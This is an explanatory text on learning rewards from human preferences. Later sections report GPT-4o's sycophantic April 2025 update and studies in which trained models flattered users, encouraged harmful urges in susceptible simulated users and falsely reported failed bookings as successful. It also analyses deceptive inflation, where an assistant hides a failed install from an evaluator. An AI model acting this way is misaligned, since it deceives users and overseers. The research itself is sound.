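Training adjusts the reward model to lower its loss, which for each comparison is −ln of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the reward model scores the left clip d = 5 higher than the right one, but the rater picks the right one. Under the plain rule, that choice has a probability of 0.0067, so the loss is about 5.0. Under the rule with slips, the probability is 0.9 × 0.0067 + 0.05 = 0.056, so the loss is about 2.9.

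The table also shows how strongly the label affects the estimate, measured as the drop in loss for each unit the reward model subtracts from d.

| d | Loss, plain | Loss, with slips | Pull, plain | Pull, with slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

With the slip term, a surprising label on a close call affects the reward model almost as much as before, while a surprising label on an obvious case has very little effect. This protects the reward model from a contractor who hits the wrong key. But the arithmetic is the same when the rater is right and the reward model is confidently wrong, so a reward model that has reached d = 10 in the wrong direction will barely change in response to correct labels.

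Leaving out the term for random answers distorts the rewards in a different way. If people answer at random 10 percent of the time, fitting the plain rule gives an estimated gap of 0.89 when the true gap is 1, but only 2.8 when the true gap is 5. This keeps the order right but shrinks large differences much more than small ones.

There is little published evidence on how much the slip term helps. Christiano and colleagues list it among the changes they found useful in early experiments, but their published tests, which removed other parts of the method one at a time, did not include removing it. The labels in those tests were simulated and always agreed with the true reward, so there were no slips to correct.

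### When the errors are not slips

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers from a language model and choose the longer one 62 percent of the time. The true gap is zero, but the plain rule gives a gap of ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49 in favour of the longer answer. The rule with slips makes this systematic error larger. It first removes the 10 percent of choices it treats as random, which raises 62 percent to (0.62 − 0.05)/0.9 = 63.3 percent and the gap to 0.55.

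The correction works as intended here. Random answers make everything else that influences the choices look weaker, so correcting for them makes every influence look stronger, including the bias toward length. Estimates of real differences in quality grow by about as much, with a gap of 1 becoming 1.13, so the balance between length and quality hardly changes. But the slip term doesn't remove the bias, and collecting more labels would only make the estimate of the false bonus more precise. Under either rule, a longer answer gets the higher score even if its content deserves 0.4 less.

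A language model can always write more, so it can exploit this error. The same calculation applies to flattery and anything else that raters favour for reasons unrelated to what they really want.

### One scale for every option

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single number, so it cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. The owner of a cleaning robot might prefer evening A to B because the floor was cleaner, B to C because the robot was quieter, and C to A because it finished sooner. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to different features dominating different comparisons. Pooling the preferences of raters with different tastes can also produce cycles.

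*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that assigning each option a single number cannot fully capture a cycle. Suppose the owner makes each of these three choices 70 percent of the time. Each choice would then require a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The three gaps would add up to 2.5, but the gaps from A to B, B to C, and C back to A must sum to zero. If the designers ask about all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the three evenings the same reward and predicts a 50 percent chance for either option in each pair. If they never ask about C and A, the fit puts A ahead of C by 1.7. Leaving out a different pair would put B or C first.

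In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the general result that when people's choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, training still finds the version of that model closest to those choices. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so the learned reward depends partly on which comparisons the designers collected.

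They checked this with simulated choices, some that followed the model and some that didn't. When they increased the data from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for choices that followed the model, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points for those that didn't. The learned rewards approached the same target in both cases, so one could not tell from the rewards alone which data fitted the model.

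### Judging a clip by its total reward

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people judge a clip by adding up the reward within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the first has the higher total, but most people would probably prefer the second.

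They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which here means how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable effects,

regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that any policy could still collect from that point. People then choose by the Boltzmann rule, but favour lower regret instead of higher reward. Suppose each step costs 1 point and a robot starts five steps from its goal. Two steps towards the goal cost 2 and leave three to go, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away also cost 2 but leave seven to go, so the regret is 4. Summed reward predicts an even split between the two clips, while regret predicts that 98 percent of choices will favour the first.

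Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people who had learned the rules and rewards of a game about a delivery van. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50, 54 and 57 percent for the choices people made, so regret was better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. With small training sets, the regret model produced near-optimal driving policies more often, while with large ones both models always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without it.

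Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices based on regret is enough to identify the best policies, but an unlimited number based on summed reward may not be, even if people follow the assumed rule perfectly.

- Adding the same constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference between two clips of equal length. A reward of −1 per step and a reward of +1 per step can therefore produce identical choices, but the first makes a robot head for the goal and the second makes it avoid the goal forever.
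- A robot can take a safe route worth 0 or a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability. Losing costs 10. The gamble is worth taking if a win pays 11, but not if it pays 9. A person who always prefers the clip with the higher total ranks winning above the safe route and the safe route above losing in both cases.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the first problem by making every episode run for a fixed time, although their stated reason was that the way an episode ends can reveal the task.

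If people do judge by regret, a learner that assumes they judge by summed reward will mistake the advantage, which is how good each action is compared with the best one available, for a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) raises this concern about the many projects that fit a summed-reward model to real human choices.

The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions when they see them, and that they prefer a good decision with an unlucky result to a bad one with a lucky result. Regret is also harder to compute, because V changes whenever the estimated reward does.

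### Knowing what the person could have chosen

The Boltzmann rule compares the chosen option with every other option the person considered, so the learner has to know what those options were. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet next to it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

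Suppose the robot initially considers "wants good value" and "likes flashy packets" equally likely, and under each hypothesis the preferred packet is worth 2 more than the other. At β = 1, the purchase has a probability of 0.12 under the first hypothesis and 0.88 under the second, so the robot becomes 88 percent sure of the wrong one. If the robot had known that the shopper saw only one packet, it would have given the purchase a probability of 1 under both hypotheses and learned nothing from it.

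Freedman and colleagues classify a robot's errors about which options a person can choose from. They sort them by how the robot's assumed set of options relates to the real set, and by whether the real set contains the best option from the two sets combined. They ignore cases where the person chooses an option outside the robot's assumed set, because the robot can detect those cases and fall back on a safe policy.

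They simulated each class in four grids containing lava and a goal. The simulated person showed the robot the best route in their set. The robot inferred how much the person cared about lava and time, then planned its own route. Regret in the table is the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real set. It can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes leads to a better policy by luck.

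| Class | Robot's assumed set | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Omits some real options | Yes | 0.04 | not given |
| A2 | Adds unavailable options | Yes | −0.04 | not given |
| A3 | Omits some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| B2 | Adds unavailable options | No | 0.23 | 1.64 |
| B3 | Omits some and adds others | No | 2.06 | 24.7 |

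The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors made no difference to the route. The first two classes mirror each other. If the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the sets turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that, in that case, the expected regret is zero when both orders are equally likely.

In class B3, the robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants. In one case, all the routes the person could show were bad, and the person picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly assumed that the person could have shown shorter routes with less lava, and it left out the other routes the person could have shown. The chosen route was the worst of those the robot considered, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long walks through lava.

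These sets were mostly random, unlike real people's. In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues gave the person a plausible bias by having them consider only routes that end at the goal. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal, which led to a loss of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume a large set of options, because this makes the mild class A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But this advice only works if the person could have chosen the best option. In the peanut example, the robot went wrong by assuming too large a set.

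Comparisons are safer than demonstrations in this respect, because the learner knows which two options were on the screen. The assumption can still fail if the rater doesn't look carefully at both.

### How much data a departure costs

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), derives a different consequence of departing from the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a learner must rank n items from comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, and the closest two items differ in reward by Δ. If people follow the model exactly, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to n log n/Δ². If their choice probabilities differ from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model by up to γ, the number grows at least in proportion to n²/γ², however small γ is.

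When items share a scale, the learner also learns something about A and C from comparing A with B and B with C. Without a shared scale, it may have to settle each pair separately, so the number of comparisons can grow with n². For 500 items, there are 124,750 pairs. In Guo's simulations, raising γ from 0 to 0.01 increased the comparisons needed from 1,847 to 15,329 for 100 items, and from 19,412 to 387,241 for 500. Guo estimates from published disagreement rates that real annotators have a γ of about 0.06 to 0.14.

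The result describes the worst case, where an adversary chooses how people depart from the model, and it holds as the number of items becomes very large. For a fixed number of items, the ordinary rate still holds while γ is below roughly Δ/n. A learner that chooses its comparisons well, instead of drawing pairs at random, can also get back to about n log n. The result is for recovering the complete order, including near-ties, which a policy may not need.

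Oddly, the formula also requires less data as γ rises. An adversary allowed to depart further from the model could still choose to depart only a little, so a larger γ shouldn't make the worst case easier. The change from n log n to n² is therefore more believable than the formula's dependence on γ.

### Does the rule have to be accurate?

One defence of the Boltzmann rule is that it doesn't need to describe people accurately, because its main benefit is to treat feedback as uncertain. As the shoe example showed, a learner must allow for some error to cope with contradictory answers, but almost any noisy rule would let it do that.

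Knox and colleagues' gamble example gives this defence some theoretical support. To decide whether to gamble, the robot needs to know how far apart the outcomes are in value. It can infer this from how often the person makes mistakes, whereas choices without noise would show only the order of the outcomes.

But this makes the shape of the noise matter. At β = 1, the plain rule predicts that people will wrongly prefer the safe route to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if a win is worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. With a 10 percent slip rate, both error rates are about 5 percent and almost impossible to tell apart. The defence works best when the learner needs only the order of the options, and is weaker when the learner has to trade one thing off against another. It doesn't help with a preference for length, because that changes which option people usually choose.

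### Training raters to fit the model

Designers can also keep the model as it is and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this without changing what people wanted. They showed raters each clip's total reward or regret, trained raters to work it out themselves, or only reworded the question. They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgement by summed reward, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgement by regret.

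Most of the tests used the delivery game. In one test, raters trained on the van and then judged clips from a spaceship game with different rewards. In another, tunnels sent the van to random places, so a good decision could turn out badly. In that test, the researchers also tried a third target, expected return, which counts where the van actually ended up, even if that was due to luck.

| Change | Target | Raters per group | Did choices move towards the target? | Did the learned reward improve? |
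|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Summed reward | 39–42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the number | Regret | 42–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train raters | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Train raters | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train raters, then switch games | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train raters, then switch games | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Summed reward | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
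| Reword the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Reword the question, random tunnels | Expected return | 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Reword the question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Showing the number had a clear effect, but it is only a proof of concept, because designers who knew the true reward wouldn't need raters. Training is more realistic, and it worked within a single game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effects were small and sometimes unintended. The wording meant to encourage expected return produced a significant shift towards regret instead.

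Training people to follow the summed-reward model brought their choices closer to it, but the learned reward got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to summed reward's identifiability problems. Raters who calculate totals carefully may also make fewer of the random mistakes that indicate how much the options differ. Either way, getting people to match a model isn't enough if answers that fit the model can't determine the reward.

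The groups were small, and the last column is based on the researchers' reading of performance curves instead of a statistical test. All the raters had learned the true reward before they started, so the results don't cover the harder case of people who are unsure what they want or who favour something irrelevant.

### What language-model training still assumes

Some of these problems matter less for language models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most training from human feedback treats a whole response as a single step, so summed reward and regret largely coincide. They expect the difference to return when models learn from longer sequences of decisions. The rater also sees both responses, so the set of options is usually clear.

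The standard loss that Pukdee and colleagues give is the plain Bradley–Terry version, without Christiano and colleagues' slip term. It still assumes a shared scale and random errors. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, makes the same assumptions.

Designers can sometimes make the model fit by controlling how they create comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it fits exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources. The fitted reward of a response is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the source of preferred responses is to produce it than the source of rejected ones. They warn that the model may not fit if someone produces the preferred response by editing the rejected one, since the two are then not independent.

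Even a perfect fit would not make the reward correct. If the preferred source is a stronger language model that also writes longer answers, length helps to distinguish the two sources, and the fitted reward will favour longer answers. The designers would not detect this by checking how well the fitted reward predicts the comparisons.

The choice of comparisons also matters in practice. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from one of four public datasets, and measured how often they matched a stronger reward model's labels on general-purpose requests. The model trained on general-purpose comparisons matched 82 percent of the labels, while two trained on data that emphasises safety matched 74 and 75 percent.

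Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, still call the Bradley–Terry model a standard assumption but acknowledge its limits. When a language model does the labelling, they propose assuming no noise and looking for a reward that agrees with every label. This may suit a labeller that rarely slips, but if the language model consistently prefers longer answers, the learner will treat each of those labels as correct.

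## User ratings as a reward: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

The raters in the last section worked for the designers, who could train them or reword the question. A chatbot's users also rate its answers, by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down when they choose. Their ratings are free and come from the people the product is meant to serve. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, using an additional reward based on these ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

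This behaviour is usually called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the incident applies the term to models that single-mindedly pursue human approval, for instance by exploiting their evaluators' quirks instead of giving better answers.

### The update and its withdrawal

The second of OpenAI's two accounts of the update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains such updates. The model first learns to imitate good answers. Then, during reinforcement learning, several signals score each of its answers, for example on correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves after training. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

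Before the release, OpenAI checked the model in three ways that bear on sycophancy.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt the model was slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy |

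OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured the model partly by thumbs-ups, which the model had just been trained to earn. A bias in the ratings would therefore have improved the trial result too.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

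OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even if user trials looked good.

### What OpenAI states and what it suspects

The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update was sycophantic because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

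The second account is more specific but also more cautious. OpenAI states as fact that the update added the thumbs signal, but presents the rest as an early assessment. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so adding it "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

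Neither account identifies the primary signal or gives the weight of each signal. Neither reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the most direct test of the ratings' effect. The incident is good evidence that OpenAI's mixture of rewards favoured flattery, but weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed.

### The assumption behind a thumbs-up

Using thumbs-ups as a reward assumes that the probability of a thumbs-up depends only on the answer's true reward, and rises with it. This allows for a lot of random error, since better answers would still get more thumbs-ups on average.

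The assumption fails if approval also depends on whether the answer agrees with the user or praises them. A language model can agree with anyone, so it can cause this error at any time. OpenAI describes the ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is compatible with this failure, because ratings can be accurate for most answers and still favour flattery.

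Suppose a user wrongly believes that a friend's restaurant is a safe place for their savings. The primary signal scores a correction at 1.0 and agreement at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores the correction at 0.3 and agreement at 0.8. If the thumbs signal has 40 percent of the weight and the primary signal has the rest, the correction scores higher by 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04. Now suppose another change adds a signal that scores both answers equally, and takes 15 percentage points of weight from the primary signal. Agreement then scores higher by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.02. The two changes together reward agreement, even though either would have passed a test for sycophancy on its own. This is one way OpenAI's suspicion could be correct.

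### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a small advantage like this changes a model's behaviour. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They assume that training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy then multiplies the starting probability of each answer y by an exponential of its reward:

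P(y) ∝ P_start(y) · exp(k · r(y)).

Here r is the learned reward and k is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. In the restaurant example, suppose the starting model agrees with the user 20 percent of the time. Agreement has a reward advantage of 0.02, so training at k = 50 raises this rate to 40 percent, and training at k = 100 raises it to 65 percent. If the correction still had its reward advantage of 0.04, training at k = 50 would have cut agreement to about 3 percent.

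Real answers of each kind vary in reward. Let m_agree be the average of exp(k · r) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m_correct the same average over its correcting ones. If p is the starting probability of agreement,

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct)/Z,

where Z is the average of exp(k · r) over all answers. Agreement therefore increases exactly when m_agree is larger than m_correct. Under weak pressure, this simply means that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. The factor p(1 − p) means that a model which almost never accepts a false claim to begin with will change very little.

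Under strong pressure, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95 percent of agreeing answers score 0 and the most charming 5 percent score 5. Agreeing answers then average 0.25. At k = 0.5, m_agree is 1.56 and m_correct is 1.65, so training reduces agreement. At k = 1, m_agree is 8.4 and m_correct is 2.7, so training increases agreement. A designer who checked only a lightly trained model would conclude that the reward discouraged flattery.

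### From raters' choices to the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the advantage to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. For each pair, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, this average equals the gap in mean reward between the two kinds of answer.

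The learned reward can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90 percent of agreeing answers each have a 60 percent chance of beating a correction, and the other 10 percent are so bad that each has only a 1 percent chance. Agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

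When raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average log-odds can have the opposite sign from the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two agreeing and two correcting answers, where the preferences contain a cycle. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, while the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07.

They also prove a limit on how far the two can diverge. Let ε be the average error in the fitted choice probabilities for these mixed pairs, and suppose all the real and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The reward gap is then at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 3 percentage points, agreement must have the higher average reward if the average log-odds exceed 0.33. The average log-odds would be 0.33 if raters chose agreement about 58 percent of the time in every pair.

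Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when users rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues only conjecture this, but if they are right, thumbs-ups are an especially risky reward, because they normally come from the person who asked the question.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

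The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The penalty is

λ = (1/k) · ln(m_agree/m_correct)

if this is positive, and zero otherwise. In the restaurant example it is 0.02, which cancels the advantage exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree with the user no more often than the starting model does, the resulting policy is the closest to the one that ordinary training would produce. A model that starts out agreeing with 20 percent of false claims will still do so after training with the penalty.

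The penalty also requires another feedback model, a program that detects when a user holds a false belief and when an answer endorses it. An answer might avoid the penalty by hinting at agreement or leaving out awkward facts, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training could exploit such detection errors.

They tested the predicted mechanism but not the penalty itself. In most of their prompts, a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and three public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. They then generated several new answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Generating more answers increased agreement on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored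 higher and reduced it on the others.

This supports the theory, although the same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the answers, so the opposite result would have been surprising. The 30 to 40 percent figure is less certain, because the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions and the reward models' scores may partly reflect differences in style. Also, at least one prompt, about the model's favourite colour, contained no factual error to correct.

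### Singling out susceptible users

An average over all users can hide a serious problem with a few of them. In Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from simulated users. Other language models played the users in four settings:

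- people describing a harmful urge to a chatbot therapist
- people asking whether to try something harmful, such as smoking
- people asking political questions that revealed their own views
- people booking a trip through a tool that failed without their seeing it

When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use and violence, endorsed extreme political views, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

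In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only a small share of users susceptible. These users approved when the model encouraged their harmful urges, while the rest preferred sound advice. Each conversation included a short description of the user, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their urges while still advising everyone else properly. The description didn't have to mention gullibility, as long as it distinguished the two groups.

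A calculation shows why so few users are enough. Suppose ordinary users give sound advice a reward of 0.7 and encouragement 0.1, while susceptible users give sound advice 0.2 and encouragement 0.9.

| Policy | Average reward with 2% susceptible |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.690 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.116 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 0.704 |

Targeting raises the average by only 0.014, which a company could easily miss. But in conversations with susceptible users, encouragement scores 0.7 higher than sound advice, so the training signal strongly favours it there.

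Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety data into the training, but harmful behaviour remained common even when this made up 75 percent of the data. It also improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which made the problem harder to notice. Those benchmarks were already poor at detecting it. After training with users of whom 2 percent were susceptible, the model scored about the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before the training.

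The second remedy used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised harmful answers well, but the model still learned to produce them from borderline cases that the filter let through.

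The study shows what training on this kind of feedback can do, but not how many real users would give it. Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the smoking setting unrealistic, and they ran no experiments with real people.

### What laboratories have found since

Meta has tested a similar reward on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which happened about once in 1,000 messages. They combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

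| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every message. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

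The reward model had looked reliable beforehand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. But the correlation showed only that it could predict hearts, and none of those versions had been trained directly on its scores. Han and colleagues still consider the method promising and prefer the smaller weight, at which they saw no repeated goodbyes.

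Another team at Meta was more sceptical. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the training of social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They conclude that models of user signals such as thumbs-ups are unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

- Users often skip a clarifying question and rate the final answer, so the signal favours long answers over questions.
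- Users tend to give thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, when flattery and thanks are common.
- Some kinds of conversation attract more positive ratings than others, so a reward model can score the topic instead of the answer.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the prediction more than it should.

Nie and colleagues still use predicted thumbs-ups to help rank candidate answers when they select training examples. The policy can then benefit from the ratings with less opportunity to exploit their errors. The main reward comes from trained annotators. Nie and colleagues also aim to stop training before the new model wins more than 65 percent of comparisons according to their reward models. They set this limit after one version won over 70 percent of comparisons according to a model trained on user traffic, while real users' engagement fell.

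In its first account of the update, OpenAI proposed giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Evidence from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, suggests that this would help with some errors but not others. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to find conversations that risked leading people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. Among conversations users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier response.

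According to Anthropic's summary of the study, when people seemed to have acted on such conversations by adopting Claude's value judgements or sending messages it had written for them, their ratings fell below the baseline. Waiting for the consequences would therefore have given a more accurate signal in these cases. But people who had come to believe something false, and appeared to act on it, still rated their conversations favourably. The people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and the classifier could only infer what they had done. If the pattern holds more widely, later ratings will miss cases where the chatbot has misled people and they never find out.

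## Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People can't penalize a mistake they never find out about. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed the hand had grasped it. They judged correctly what they thought had happened, and were neither careless nor swayed by flattery.

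The ordinary comparison model assumes that the evaluator sees everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when the learner sees everything but the evaluator doesn't. In one example, a ChatGPT user rates an answer without seeing the web pages the model consulted.

### Comparing what seems to have happened

Let a history s be everything that really happened, and let G(s) be its total true reward. The evaluator sees only an observation o of it, such as a log file or a video, and forms a belief B(s | o), which is the probability that history s lies behind observation o. The evaluator's estimate of the total reward is then an average over the possible histories:

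(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s).

B is a matrix with one row for each observation and one column for each history. To compare two observations, the evaluator applies the Boltzmann rule to these estimates instead of the true totals:

P(o over o′) = σ(β · ((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′))).

A learner trained in the usual way ignores B and treats the choices as if they reflected G directly. If each history always produces the same observation and the comparisons are unlimited, the learner gives each history the score that the evaluator gives to its observation. Lang and colleagues call this score G_obs. Training should maximise J, the average of G over the histories a policy produces. It instead maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, which measures how good those histories look to the evaluator. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, because it fits the same choices.

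### Two ways to look better

A policy can look better by making the evaluator overestimate bad work or by stopping them from underestimating good work. In the AXRP interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrates both with a child who would rather play than clean the house. Like the cleaning robot, the child can sweep the dirt under the couch. The child can also carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see the work being done, though this takes longer and gets in the way of the television.

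Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates the histories a policy produces, and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underrates them. Lang and colleagues compare the trained policy with the best policy for the true reward.

- Deceptive inflation means that the trained policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs than the best policy.
- Overjustification means that it has a lower E⁻ and a lower J, so the evaluator is better informed about good work but the true reward suffers.

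Neither definition refers to what the learner knows or intends. Emmons describes a learner that finds such behaviour by trial and error, without having to model the evaluator's mind.

Lang and colleagues prove that a trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if it isn't truly the best policy and the best policy isn't among those that look best to the evaluators.

1. For any single history, either the overestimate or the underestimate is zero, so the overestimate minus the underestimate equals G_obs − G.
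2. Averaging over the histories a policy produces gives E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J.
3. The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is really worse. Its J_obs is higher and its J is lower, so J_obs − J is larger.
4. E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger too, which requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both.
5. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation. A lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

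For example, suppose the best policy is worth 10 but looks worth 8 to the evaluator, while the trained policy is worth 7 but looks worth 9. On average, the evaluator underestimates the best policy by 2 and overestimates the trained policy by 2, a difference of 4 points in the trained policy's favour.

The theorem requires that each history always produces the same observation, that the evaluator follows the modified choice rule, and that training finds the policy with the highest J_obs. It classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they happen or how severe they are. The result follows mostly from the definitions, since any policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse must have gained from some of the evaluator's errors.

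### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software while the evaluator reads the log. Installing the graphics drivers is worth 1. The assistant can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics chips. The attempt succeeds with probability p. Success is worth 10 and failure is worth −5. The assistant can also add a command that discards error messages, which makes a failure worth −(5 + r), where r reflects how much the evaluator dislikes having failures hidden.

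When the log shows only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there or hidden a failure. Let h be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure.

A visible failure brings the total to 1 − 5 = −4. After a hidden failure, the evaluator's estimate is

(1 − h) · 1 + h · (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

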